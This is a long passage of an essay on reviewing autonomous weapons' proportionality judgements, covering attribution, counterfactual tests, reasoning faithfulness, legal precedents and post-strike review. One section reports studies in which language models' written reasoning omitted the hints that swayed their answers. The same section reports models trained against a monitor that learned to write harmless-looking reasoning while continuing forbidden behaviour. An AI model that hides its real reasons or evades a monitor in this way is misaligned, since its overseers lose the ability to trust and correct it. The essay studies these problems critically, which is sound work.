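An attribution method that starts from the actual scene and switches the lights on assigns the windows zero, because the forecast stays at 1.5. One that starts from a house with lit windows and a vehicle and switches the lights off assigns the windows the whole 2.5 drop in the forecast. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders of changing the facts and assigns each fact 1.25. All three results correctly describe the same network. A reviewer who received only the zero might conclude that the software ignored the windows and approve it for use during a blackout.

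Attribution for images usually highlights regions of the picture. A bright patch over a window would show that the window mattered, but not whether the network responded to its darkness, its shutters or a missing pane. Attribution also cannot assign any influence to the report about displaced families, because the weapon never received it.

### Counterfactual queries

A counterfactual query uses the method of the consistency tests to explain a particular attack. The reviewer changes one fact and runs the same version of the software again. Here, adding headquarters' report that the house was full shows that the weapon would have held its fire. The software therefore responds to such reports, and the reviewer should find out why this one didn't arrive. If the forecast had stayed at 1.5 despite the report, the software would have a much more serious fault.

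This method can also reveal how a system weighs lives when nobody wrote down a limit. The reviewer raises the number of expected deaths step by step until the verdict changes. If the system permits an attack at 5 expected deaths and refuses it at 6, its limit for that target is between 5 and 6. The reviewer then repeats the test with a target of less military value, such as a launcher with a broken axle. If the limit stays the same, the system is not accounting for the lower military advantage. The reviewer can also add a smaller munition or a ten-minute delay as an option and check whether the system selects the less harmful one.

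*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used such experiments to explain odd behaviour in language models. One model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The model had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

The researchers then tested three tools that turn a model's internal activity into descriptions people can read. They gave another AI system a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. Similar tools had helped auditors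 find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, so these tools may still be useful. But the result suggests that a reviewer who can rerun a system should do so before relying on a description of its internal activity.

Counterfactual queries can also miss facts that matter only in combination. In the example with the dark windows, neither switching on the lights nor adding a vehicle changes the forecast, but doing both raises it. Testing every combination of 20 true-or-false facts would take 1,048,576 queries. An edited image may also look unlike anything a camera would record, and the network might respond to the editing itself. Reviewers can reduce this problem by using real photographs of similar houses, but these usually differ in more than one fact.

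Some verdicts may have no reason that anyone could usefully state. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out behaviours that changed erratically after trivial rewording, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah. That made sense for their research, but a weapons reviewer should keep such cases. If moving a tree two metres in the image changes the system's verdict from refusal to attack, that instability is a reason to reject the system.

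### Models simple enough to read

Developers could avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read directly. A simple model might estimate the number of people in a house like this:

1. Start with 4 people.
2. Subtract 2 if the windows are dark.
3. Subtract 1 if no vehicle is outside.
4. Add 8 if a report says that displaced families have moved in.

A lawyer can see that this model treats darkness as evidence of absence, and can object before anyone installs it. The lawyer would also see if a developer had left out the last line. If the limit and the list of alternatives were written down, the lawyer could follow the calculation from the facts to the verdict.

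The weapon still has to establish from a camera image that the windows are dark, and it will probably use a learned network to do this. The reviewer can then read how the weapon used that fact, but not how the network arrived at it. Even so, this is a large improvement, because a person can look at the image to check whether the windows were dark, which isn't possible with a 70% probability.

The main objection to requiring readable models is that they may perform worse. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make large networks more readable by forcing most of their connections to zero. The resulting networks contain smaller circuits that researchers can identify more easily, but the networks must be much bigger to perform as well as ordinary ones, which is impractical for modern language models. *Algorithmic fog of war* explains why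 armed forces feel pressure to accept opacity. They want automation most in complicated, changing places, where they need it for tasks that people do by intuition and can't put into rules. One of its examples is judging whether an attack would cause "too many" civilian casualties.

Suppose a readable model wrongly predicts that 80 of 1,000 occupied houses are empty, and an opaque one makes the same mistake with 50. Choosing the readable model puts the people in 30 more houses at risk. That would be hard to justify unless engineers could fix at least 30 of its mistakes by reading it. A readable model is easier to justify for the part of the system that compares harm with advantage, because experts disagree about the right comparison and so nobody can show that an opaque model does it more accurately.

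### Reasoning written by a language model

A language model can write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers. In the launcher case, it might write that the windows are dark, that few civilians are likely to be there, that the launcher is ready to fire, and that waiting would endanger a nearby town. This text covers everything on the reviewer's list in plain language, so the method looks like the most useful of the four.

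It is only useful to a reviewer if it is a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the output and not merely a plausible account of it. According to Barez and colleagues, faithful reasoning identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It need not describe every internal calculation. They break this down into requirements that a reviewer could apply to the launcher case:

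- Each step should matter. If the verdict stays the same when the reasoning says that the windows are lit, the remark about dark windows was probably decoration.
- The conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and not on something else, such as an operator's message that headquarters wants the launcher destroyed.
- The reasoning should disclose every factor that made an important difference.

They also want the reasoning to be sound but don't strictly require it, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately. If a model gave no weight to the residents' lives, a faithful account of its reasoning would be very useful to a reviewer.

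### Experiments on faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue that could influence the model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

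Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) describes its design and results in *Lie to Me*. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and, where a hint had influenced the answer, counted how often the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a reviewer should not take detail as a sign of honesty.

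Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced when it switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question. Young then used a language model to check the written reasoning in these cases, and it classified 69.7% as acknowledging reliance on the hint. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size.

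Young also used a second method, which accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other language models. It gave a higher overall rate of 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed sharply about some hints:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
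| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the expert's opinion probably arises because models' written reasoning often mentions the expert without identifying the opinion as the deciding factor. A weapon could receive a similar hint in a message that an experienced analyst believes the house is empty. If its written reasoning mentioned the analyst and then discussed the windows at length, a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the windows had determined the weapon's judgement.

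DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates therefore depend heavily on how researchers run the test, so an armed force could not rely on a published rate for its own system.

What a reviewer can learn also depends on which text the armed force keeps. Many models produce a private reasoning trace before a shorter answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A reviewer who saw only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

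### What the experiments can tell a weapons reviewer

A model can leave out the hint and still give a partly accurate account. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and gives examples in which a hint changed the written argument without appearing in it. In those cases, the new argument might really have produced the answer. Suppose the analyst's message leads a model to argue that dark windows mean an empty house, and this argument leads it to attack. The reviewer would learn the immediate reason for the attack, but not that the model would have held its fire if it had seen the same windows without the message.

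Written reasoning can also differ from a model's actual calculation when nobody has planted a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculated the side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 without noting the change. A model forecasting harm could similarly write that 5 people are in the house, then calculate with 2. Barez and colleagues also describe Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers examined its internal activity and found that it combined a rough estimate with other calculations. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches will persist, because these networks do many things in parallel while a written explanation presents one step after another.

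Almost all of this evidence comes from exam questions and puzzles, so it might understate how reliable written reasoning is in harder tasks. Barez and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs the written steps to reach the answer. That might be true of a long casualty calculation, but perhaps not of the verdict that 5 deaths are excessive, which a model can produce without intermediate steps.

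Training a model to give better reasons could backfire. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training rewarded models for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the forbidden behaviour. An armed force that trained a model until military lawyers approved of its explanations might get the same result. Progress in AI may not solve the problem either. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

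Developers still often rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 research papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought. They found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Among papers on autonomous robots, which they also checked by hand, 14 of 37 did so. Explicit reasoning improved legal compliance in the WARBENCH experiment, but better performance doesn't justify assuming that the reasoning is faithful. A model may decide better after listing considerations even if the list omits what determined its decision.

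The written account is still useful because it suggests what to change in a counterfactual query, which the reviewer otherwise has to guess. This guesswork is the biggest weakness of such queries, and the account helps reduce it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factors given as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implied. If a weapon's written reasoning gives dark windows as the reason for an attack, the reviewer can rerun the case with lit windows. A changed verdict supports the account, while an unchanged one casts doubt on it unless another fact, such as the missing vehicle, was also enough to produce the attack.

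### The argument from opacity

These difficulties suggest a general argument against letting learned systems judge proportionality:

1. A lawful proportionality judgement must rest on proper reasons.
2. To verify a judgement, a reviewer must be able to find out what the reasons were.
3. Nobody can find out a learned system's reasons.
4. Therefore nobody can verify a learned system's proportionality judgement.

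*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that using fully opaque AI could violate the law of armed conflict, because commanders couldn't foresee what it would do and states couldn't find the causes of its failures. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states require explainability and traceability, among other safeguards. But states disagree about whether to adopt those two terms for autonomous weapons.

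A lawful judgement probably doesn't have to rest on proper reasons, because the reasonable military commander standard seems to concern only the conclusion. Suppose an officer approves a strike partly out of hatred for the people of a village. If a competent commander could have approved it on the same information, the officer's hatred doesn't make the expected harm excessive. A weapon that reached an acceptable judgement because of an irrelevant shadow would also seem to comply with the rule.

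Defenders of the argument can answer that the law also governs how attackers form their expectations. Attackers have to take relevant information into account, and a system that disregarded a report about displaced families would have failed to do this even if the house turned out to be empty. More importantly, a system's reasons help reviewers predict whether its later judgements will be right. A system that treats dark windows as a sign that a house is empty may be right in one village and wrong in the next, where frightened families are sitting in the dark. A reviewer who has to decide whether 100 weapons with the same software can keep flying needs to know whether the software was right by luck. So even if a lawful judgement doesn't require proper reasons, verification is much harder without them.

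Another objection to requiring that reviewers be able to find out the system's reasons is that they can't directly observe a commander's reasons either. People also rationalise, giving reasons that didn't drive their decisions. In Statman and colleagues' study, academics' limits shifted with the order of the scenarios, though officers' limits showed no significant shift. Presumably none of the academics affected would have given that order as a reason. *Algorithmic fog of war* compares intuitive judgement with riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. If courts can review commanders who don't fully know their own reasons, it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard.

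The usual answer is that a commander can be questioned and held to account. An investigator can ask why the commander accepted 2 deaths, compare the answer with messages sent at the time, and interview the staff officer who objected. Knowing this may happen gives the commander a reason to read the reports carefully. If the answers are bad, the armed force can retrain, dismiss or prosecute the commander.

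This answer is right about accountability but overstates what questioning a commander can reveal. A commander facing prison has a motive to lie, and an honest one may misremember. Nobody who has learned that 9 people died can judge the attack again as if they didn't know. A reviewer can run software a thousand times on the original information, without the deaths or the earlier runs affecting the results. In this respect, a reviewer can examine a learned system more thoroughly than they can examine a person.

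Accountability is harder to replace. Engineers can correct a network, but fear of punishment can't make it careful. The law puts its duties on people, and opacity makes it harder to show that those people were at fault. *Algorithmic fog of war* discusses an American case about a trading program that placed false orders to manipulate the market. The court relied heavily on testimony that the defendant had asked for the program to do this. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, prosecutors might have failed to prove intent. The commander in the launcher case can explain the limit of 2 but can truthfully say that nobody could have known why the software treated the house as empty, and the developers may be able to say the same. *Algorithmic fog of war* therefore warns that opacity can shield users and designers by keeping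 them ignorant.

Reviewers can already find out some of a learned system's reasons if they can rerun it, even without a complete account of its parameters. If adding a hospital sign to the building never changes the forecast or the verdict, they have found a serious fault. If headquarters' report reliably stops the attack, they have some reassurance about how the system treats one important fact.

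The best reply is that partial access reveals faults more easily than it rules them out. Reviewers test the facts they think of. They might try lit windows, parked vehicles and reports of displaced families, and never discover that the network also treats a satellite dish as a sign of a command post. An enemy may exploit that fault, or a family may be harmed by it, before any reviewer finds it. This is a good reason to doubt that a review has explained a system completely, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible, since investigators of human decisions also miss questions they should have asked.

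How much a reviewer needs to know a system's reasons depends on what the system decides. A reviewer can use casualty records to identify a bad forecaster without understanding how it works, but those records can't show that a system gives civilian lives too little weight. If the system itself decides what civilian harm is excessive, the reviewer has to find the points at which its judgements change and ask whether a competent commander could have accepted those points.

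## Judging an attack by the information available at the time

The proportionality rule covers harm that "may be expected" and advantage "anticipated", and both terms refer to the time before the attack. The forecast was 1.5 deaths, and nine people died in the house beside the launcher. Those deaths may be evidence that the forecast was bad, but they don't by themselves make the attack unlawful.

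Suppose the forecast is accurate and ten commanders each launch the same weapon in the same situation. On average, seven attacks would kill nobody, two would kill 3 people and one would kill 9. Reviewers who compared the actual deaths with the limit of 2 would clear seven commanders and condemn three, although all ten made the same decision on the same information. They would also clear a reckless commander who happened to kill nobody.

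### The Rendulic ruling

Military lawyers often call this principle the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg. In the autumn of 1944, his army was retreating from Finland into northern Norway. Finland had made peace with the Soviet Union, Soviet troops were pursuing him, and Germany had recalled four of his best divisions, about half his strength. Rendulic knew that the Soviets could follow by land or come ashore behind him, but the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. His troops removed most of the population of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports. The Soviets never followed as far as he had expected.

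The judgment appears in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). One charge against the defendant concerned the destruction of property, which the law then allowed if the necessities of war urgently required it. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might well have been unnecessary, but held that they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They acquitted him on this charge, though not on others. Because the judges did not weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage, lawyers apply the ruling to proportionality by analogy.

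The ruling leaves some doubt about how careful a commander must be. The judges asked whether Rendulic had acted within the limits of "honest judgment", a test that a sincere but incompetent officer might pass. But they also expected him to have considered all the factors and possibilities. The reasonable military commander standard is clearer because honesty alone does not satisfy it.

In the same judgment, the judges ruled that generals in charge of occupied territory could not deny knowledge of reports sent to their headquarters, and had to demand better ones if the reports were inadequate. The United Nations War Crimes Commission quotes the judges as saying that a general who fails to obtain complete information cannot plead "his own dereliction as a defence". These generals had received reports of mass killings over many months, so this part of the judgment doesn't necessarily apply to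 a single report that goes astray during a two-hour mission.

Reviewers can also be badly informed. *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage* argues that Rendulic's judges did not consider all the available information. It points out that another Nuremberg tribunal had convicted his superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts 500 days earlier. To judge a decision as it looked at the time, a court needs good records of what the commander knew.

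### What states declared about available information

Several states attached declarations to Additional Protocol I about the information that counts. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, collects them. They all look to the time of the decision, but their wording differs:

| State | Information that counts |
|---|---|
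| Austria | Information "actually available" at the time |
| Germany | All information available to the person responsible, without hindsight |
| Australia, Italy, Netherlands | Information from all sources that is available to those responsible |
| Ireland, New Zealand, United Kingdom | Information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to them |
| Canada | Information "reasonably available", and nothing that came to light later |
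| Belgium | Relevant information then available that the commander could feasibly obtain |

Algeria and Egypt made similar declarations, so the idea isn't peculiar to Western armed forces.

The differences could decide the launcher case if the commander never saw headquarters' report about the displaced families. On a narrow reading of Austria's wording, the report doesn't count because the commander did not have it. Under the British wording, it counts if a routine request would have produced it. Belgium's wording similarly depends on whether getting the report was feasible. It is unclear how much weight to give these differences, since each declaration records only how one state understands the treaty and most parties made no declaration on this point.

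### Evidence-relative and fact-relative permissibility

Philosophers make a similar distinction. An act is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it is right given the evidence available to the person deciding, and in the fact-relative sense if it is right given the actual facts. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2022) borrows these terms from Derek Parfit and applies them to military AI.

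In one of his examples, a commander can reach an objective in two ways. The evidence indicates that plan A will kill 10 civilians and plan B will kill 100, and the objective justifies 10 deaths but not 100. The commander chooses A, but for reasons nobody could have anticipated, the figures are the wrong way round and A kills 100 civilians. Choosing A was permissible given the evidence but not given the facts.

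Chapa thinks the evidence-relative sense is suited to deciding whether the commander deserves blame, and the fact-relative sense to describing who was wrongly harmed. Critics say fact-relative rules can't guide action, because nobody can obey a rule that depends on facts they have no access to. A commander told to avoid plans that will in fact kill too many people can only consult the evidence and choose A again.

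The actual deaths still matter, because with better evidence the same commander would have chosen B and 90 more people would have lived. The evidence is fixed at the moment of decision, but the armed force has had months or years to improve it. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a moral duty to improve the evidence, and that with learned systems this means making the systems easier to understand and teaching commanders how the systems fail.

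### The 2002 strike on Salah Shehadeh

On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City to kill Salah Shehadeh, a senior Hamas commander. The bomb killed him, his wife and his 15-year-old daughter, along with people in neighbouring buildings. The Israeli government counts 13 civilians killed, while the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights (2011) counts 14, including eight children, and about 150 injured.

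After a petition to the Supreme Court, Israel appointed a commission, which reported in 2011. According to *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, the Israeli government's summary of the report, the harm was disproportionate in hindsight, but the decision-makers had expected it to be proportionate. Most of the senior officials involved said they would not have gone ahead if they had foreseen the result. They had already called off the operation twice because Shehadeh's daughter was in the house. The commission found no crime and recommended no measures against individuals.

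The commission blamed the difference between expected and actual harm mainly on poor intelligence about the garage and huts next door, where most of the civilians died. The security service had spent a long time gathering information about Shehadeh but only a few days on his neighbours. More searching might also have exposed the operation. The commission said these pressures could explain the failure but not justify it.

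The commission found that the planners had not sufficiently understood how uncertain their information was, and that they had given too much weight to killing Shehadeh and too little to the risk to civilians. These findings are more critical than the account often given of the case, as simply one of good faith and bad luck. A reviewer could make both criticisms without knowing how many people died. If the planners knew that their information about the huts was incomplete, they should have included the chance that families were sleeping there in the harm they expected.

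The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights also says that the authorities had considered that about 10 civilians might die. If that was roughly their forecast, an outcome of 13 or 14 was not much worse than expected, and bad intelligence explains little of the death toll. The main question would then be whether 10 deaths were excessive, which experts might well dispute. The government's summary gives no figure for the harm the planners expected, so a reader can't determine from it how wrong their forecast was.

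Two of the commission's recommendations would also help anyone reviewing a machine's judgements. The commission said that the security service must tell everyone involved when information is incomplete, and that someone must keep a transcript of each decision as it is made. Without a transcript, officials have to reconstruct their forecast from memory after they have seen the result.

### The 2009 strike near Kunduz

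In September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, and the tankers got stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, feared an attack on the base. Infrared video from an aircraft showed people around the tankers, but not whether they were fighters. An informant said they were all insurgents, and Klein had his staff phone the informant at least seven times to check this. The American aircrew suggested flying low over the crowd first to scatter it, but Klein declined. They dropped two 500-pound bombs on his orders.

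Many of the people were villagers collecting fuel. Nobody established exactly how many died, but Germany later made payments for 91 dead and 11 injured people without accepting legal liability.

Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in April 2010. The war crime requires the attacker to have expected the civilian harm, and the prosecutor found that Klein was convinced only insurgents were present. The prosecutor also considered the strike lawful given the information Klein had. Abdul Hanan, whose two young sons died in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court found unanimously that the investigation had been adequate. His complaint concerned the investigation, so the judges did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

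A commander who expects no civilian deaths can easily judge an attack proportionate, because any real advantage is enough when no harm is expected. The harder question is whether he should have expected some deaths. Klein's repeated calls show that he took this question seriously, but seven calls to one informant mostly test whether the informant's account stays the same. Similarly, a weapon that photographs the same dark windows seven times collects more data but no independent evidence about who is inside.

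### Whose information counts when a system decides

Klein and the planners of the Shehadeh strike received the information and made the decisions themselves. In the launcher case, the commander authorised the mission before anyone knew about the house. The weapon's software, which developers had trained on other data, made the forecast from its sensor data, and headquarters held the report. A reviewer could treat what the commander knew, the sensor data, the training data or the report as the information available at the time.

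Suppose the commander expected most launchers to be in open fields and attacks to cause an average of 0.4 deaths each. Suppose also that all the developers' training images came from towns that no displaced families had reached.

| Whose information | What it supports | Verdict with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's at activation | 0.4 expected deaths for a typical launcher | Permit |
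| The weapon's sensor data at the moment of attack | 1.5 expected deaths | Permit |
| The training data | No reliable forecast for a town with displaced families | Hold fire |
| Headquarters' report | 6 expected deaths | Forbid |

The commander's information is the natural starting point, because the treaty and the declarations both address the people responsible for an attack. But this information can't be enough by itself, because the commander's figure would still be 0.4 even if the weapon's camera showed twenty children in the yard.

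Using the sensor data fixes that problem, but it makes the result depend on which sensors the designers installed. A weapon without a camera would have no evidence of the children.

The training data contains no evidence about this house, but it helps a reviewer decide how much to trust the forecast of 1.5. A commander can't inspect a million images but can read a page on where and when they came from and what they leave out. If the commander reads there that the data includes no displaced families, and the roads are full of them, that is a good reason not to rely on the forecast.

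The fourth option, counting everything the force held anywhere, protects civilians best but can lead investigators to judge the attack with hindsight. A large armed force may receive thousands of reports a day, many of them wrong. After almost any disaster, an investigator will probably find a report that would have prevented it. Holding that report against the commander is fair only if there was a practicable way to deliver it and somebody had reason at the time to connect it with the attack.

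The declarations therefore suggest that a reviewer should use the information that the responsible people had or could reasonably have obtained, including by equipping the weapon to collect or receive it. On this view, the 1.5 is provisional until the reviewer finds out why the report did not arrive.

### Between activation and attack

The report's timing matters too. Suppose the commander activates the weapon at 14:00 and it attacks at 15:30. If headquarters received the report at 13:00, the planners had an hour to find it. If they could feasibly have found it in that time, a reviewer should judge their decision using 6 expected deaths for this house.

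If the report arrived at 14:30, it was too late to affect the decision to launch, but the duty to cancel or suspend the attack under Article 57(2)(b) still applied. With a working radio link, headquarters could send the weapon the new information or recall it. Somebody has to compare incoming reports with the area where the weapon is flying, because otherwise the danger may never become apparent to anyone who can act on it. The military advantage can also change, since a launcher that fires its last rocket at 15:00 may be worth much less as a target at 15:30.

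Without a radio link, nobody can call off the attack. According to the Verdragenbank collection, the United Kingdom understands the duty to cancel an attack as applying only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to do so. France's declaration requires only normal precautions, based on the information available to the person deciding. A state could try to use such wording to argue that nobody has a duty to recall a weapon that cannot be recalled.

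That argument fails if the reviewer goes back to the launch. The commander knew at 14:00 that the weapon would be out of reach and that families were moving around the town. Let *q* be the probability that families move into the house without the weapon detecting them. If they do, the expected number of deaths is 6, and otherwise it is 1.5. The mean is

1.5(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 1.5 + 4.5*q*,

which exceeds the limit of 2 when *q* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. If the chance of families moving in is 5% in each hour, *q* is 9.75% after two hours and 14.3% after three. The mean is then 1.94 for an attack at the end of two hours, just within the limit, and 2.14 at the end of three, which is over it. This is one reason for a commander to restrict how long a weapon may operate. The commander doesn't need to know which house will fill up, only how quickly the information is going out of date.

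### Does ignorance excuse a machine?

Judging attacks by the available information seems to reward armed forces for using badly informed weapons. The argument goes like this:

1. An attack is lawful if the harm was not excessive on the information available to whoever decided.
2. When a weapon decides, it has only the information that its sensors and software provide.
3. A weapon with less information will often forecast less harm, because it fails to detect people.
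4. So an armed force can make more of its attacks lawful by giving its weapons less information.

Suppose two forces consider attacking the same house. One force's weapon is connected to headquarters, forecasts 6 deaths and does not attack. The other force leaves out the connection to save money, and its weapon forecasts 1.5 deaths and attacks. If the argument is right, the second attack is lawful even though it kills the families inside.

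The second premise is the weak one, because the decision-makers include the people who chose the weapon, knew what it could not detect and sent it to a town. They must also look for information, since Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that this duty applies at every stage of using a decision-support system, including choosing the system, choosing the features by which it recognises targets, and locating a particular target. He quotes the committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor, which said that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system". Otherwise, Wolf says, attackers could carefully decide that a factory is a lawful target and then bomb a similar one by mistake because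 they flew too high to tell the two apart.

Wolf writes about mistaking civilians for targets, which is a matter of distinction. Extending the duty to civilians near a lawful target needs a further argument. The article also requires attackers to verify that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking the objective, and the Protocol prohibits attacks that cause excessive harm. The duty therefore arguably covers information about who is in the house. It would also be strange if attackers had to make a serious effort to identify the launcher but none to find out who lived next to it.

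The duty covers only feasible precautions, which several states define in their declarations as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Sending the report to the weapon might have taken a few seconds of radio time and carried some risk that the enemy would detect the signal. Based on the information headquarters had, it would have prevented 6 expected deaths. Leaving out the connection between headquarters and the weapon is therefore hard to defend, unless the signal would have endangered many people.

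The information available to a weapon's users also includes its known faults. Chapa compares learned systems with bombs, whose accuracy armed forces measure by the distance from the target within which half of them land. That distance was about 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War. Commanders couldn't predict where a particular bomb would fall, but they knew that many would miss and could allow for it. Similarly, if tests show that the software classifies 1 in 10 occupied houses as empty, a commander can't treat its forecasts as free of that error.

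The argument is stronger against criminal liability, because a commander who never saw the report can truthfully deny knowing about the families. Klein's case ended in a similar way. If an armed force broke the rule through careless design, there might therefore be no conviction, even if the state is responsible for the breach.

### Does faster processing raise the standard?

Suppose headquarters receives 400 reports during the two-hour mission. A clerk who reads one every three minutes would read only 40, so the report about the families would probably go unread. Software could compare all 400 with the launcher's location in seconds. If the force has such software, finding the report is feasible.

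Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an American artillery officer and law student, makes this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). She discusses counterfire, or shooting back at enemy artillery, which closely resembles the launcher case. She argues that systems that sort large amounts of data change what information is "available", and that commanders must learn how these systems work and use them properly. In her view, a commander who ignores them might fail to assess the available information in good faith. She does not think the law requires any particular technology, or that commanders must follow every recommendation. She also says the law allows fewer precautions when enemy guns are already firing than in a planned attack.

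A higher standard for better-equipped forces seems right, since "feasible" has always depended on the means available. This standard could discourage a force from buying the software, because a force without it can say it had no way to read 400 reports. But the duty of effective intelligence gathering sets a minimum standard, and armed forces have strong military reasons to want the software.

Speed helps civilians only if the force uses some of the time it saves for checking. Five officers working for two hours can give each of 5 targets 120 minutes of an officer's attention, but each of 50 targets only 12. Wolf points out that a slower method with fewer mistakes may be a precaution, although using it means attacking fewer targets. The lack of time is real when the enemy is about to fire, but a force that chose to attack ten times as many targets has much less excuse for having no time to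 check them.

More information can also make a forecast worse. Ezekannagha warns that outdated inputs can distort proportionality assessments, and recommends that units check their databases on a schedule and assign named people to keep them current. An old report that the house is empty could be more dangerous than no report, because the software might treat it as confirmation that the dark windows mean nobody is inside.

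### Gaps that a system cannot notice

The duty to look for missing information depends on somebody noticing that it is missing. Software might give two houses the same 70% chance of being empty. For the first, an hour of camera footage showed nobody. For the second, the weapon has no recent information, so the software used the average for similar houses in its training data. Anyone who knew how the two forecasts were made would want to investigate the second house before attacking.

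Engineers can deal with some of these gaps. The software could report how much evidence supports each forecast and when the latest report arrived. A written rule could stop the weapon from firing if it has received nothing about the neighbourhood for six hours. Without such measures, a learned system may carry on despite the gaps, as the language models in the WARBENCH experiment usually did.

A rule about missing reports doesn't help if the developers never thought of the relevant fact. Anna Greipl describes a related problem in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A system that identifies threats by how people move may have no training data on people with disabilities, so it could classify a civilian who walks differently as a threat. Operators may miss the mistake if the result fits what they already believe. Nothing would trigger a warning, because no data feed has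 failed and no report is late.

People sometimes notice gaps in their information that nobody prepared them for. An officer who sees roads crowded with families may realise that they will need somewhere to sleep, even if no report mentions it. But this ability is unreliable. The planners of the strike on Shehadeh were experienced and discussed the risk to civilians at length, but the commission found that they had misjudged how uncertain their information was.

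The legal duty falls on people, so the weapon does not have to detect every gap in its data. The commander can meet the duty in other ways, such as sending a drone to watch the town or having an officer ask what the data leaves out. But if families are moving from house to house, the facts can change after the last person has checked them. A commander who leaves the decision to a weapon that can't detect such changes, when someone could feasibly have kept watch, should not be able to use the fact that the weapon lacked the information as an excuse.

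## Reviewing attacks afterwards

The nine deaths in the launcher case don't make the attack unlawful, because its legality depends on the information available to the commander at the time. But they are evidence about the weapon's forecast, and reviewers can combine them with the results of other attacks. What reviewers can learn depends on the number of attacks, the accuracy of the death counts, and which records the armed force kept.

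### Comparing forecasts with deaths

The weapon forecast a 10% chance of 9 deaths, so this outcome is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose that with headquarters' report the software would have forecast a 50% chance of 3 deaths and a 50% chance of 9, for a mean of 6. Nine deaths are five times as likely under that forecast as under the weapon's. This gives a reviewer a reason to look further, but outcomes with a 10% chance happen too often for one of them to prove the forecast wrong.

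A series of attacks is a much better test of calibration, which is the match between forecasts and outcomes over many cases. Suppose the weapon makes 100 attacks, each with the forecast from the launcher case. The expected total is 150 deaths. To find how far the total might stray from 150 by chance, start with the variance of a single attack, which is the mean of the squared number of deaths minus the square of the mean:

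0.7 × 0² + 0.2 × 3² + 0.1 × 9² − 1.5² = 7.65.

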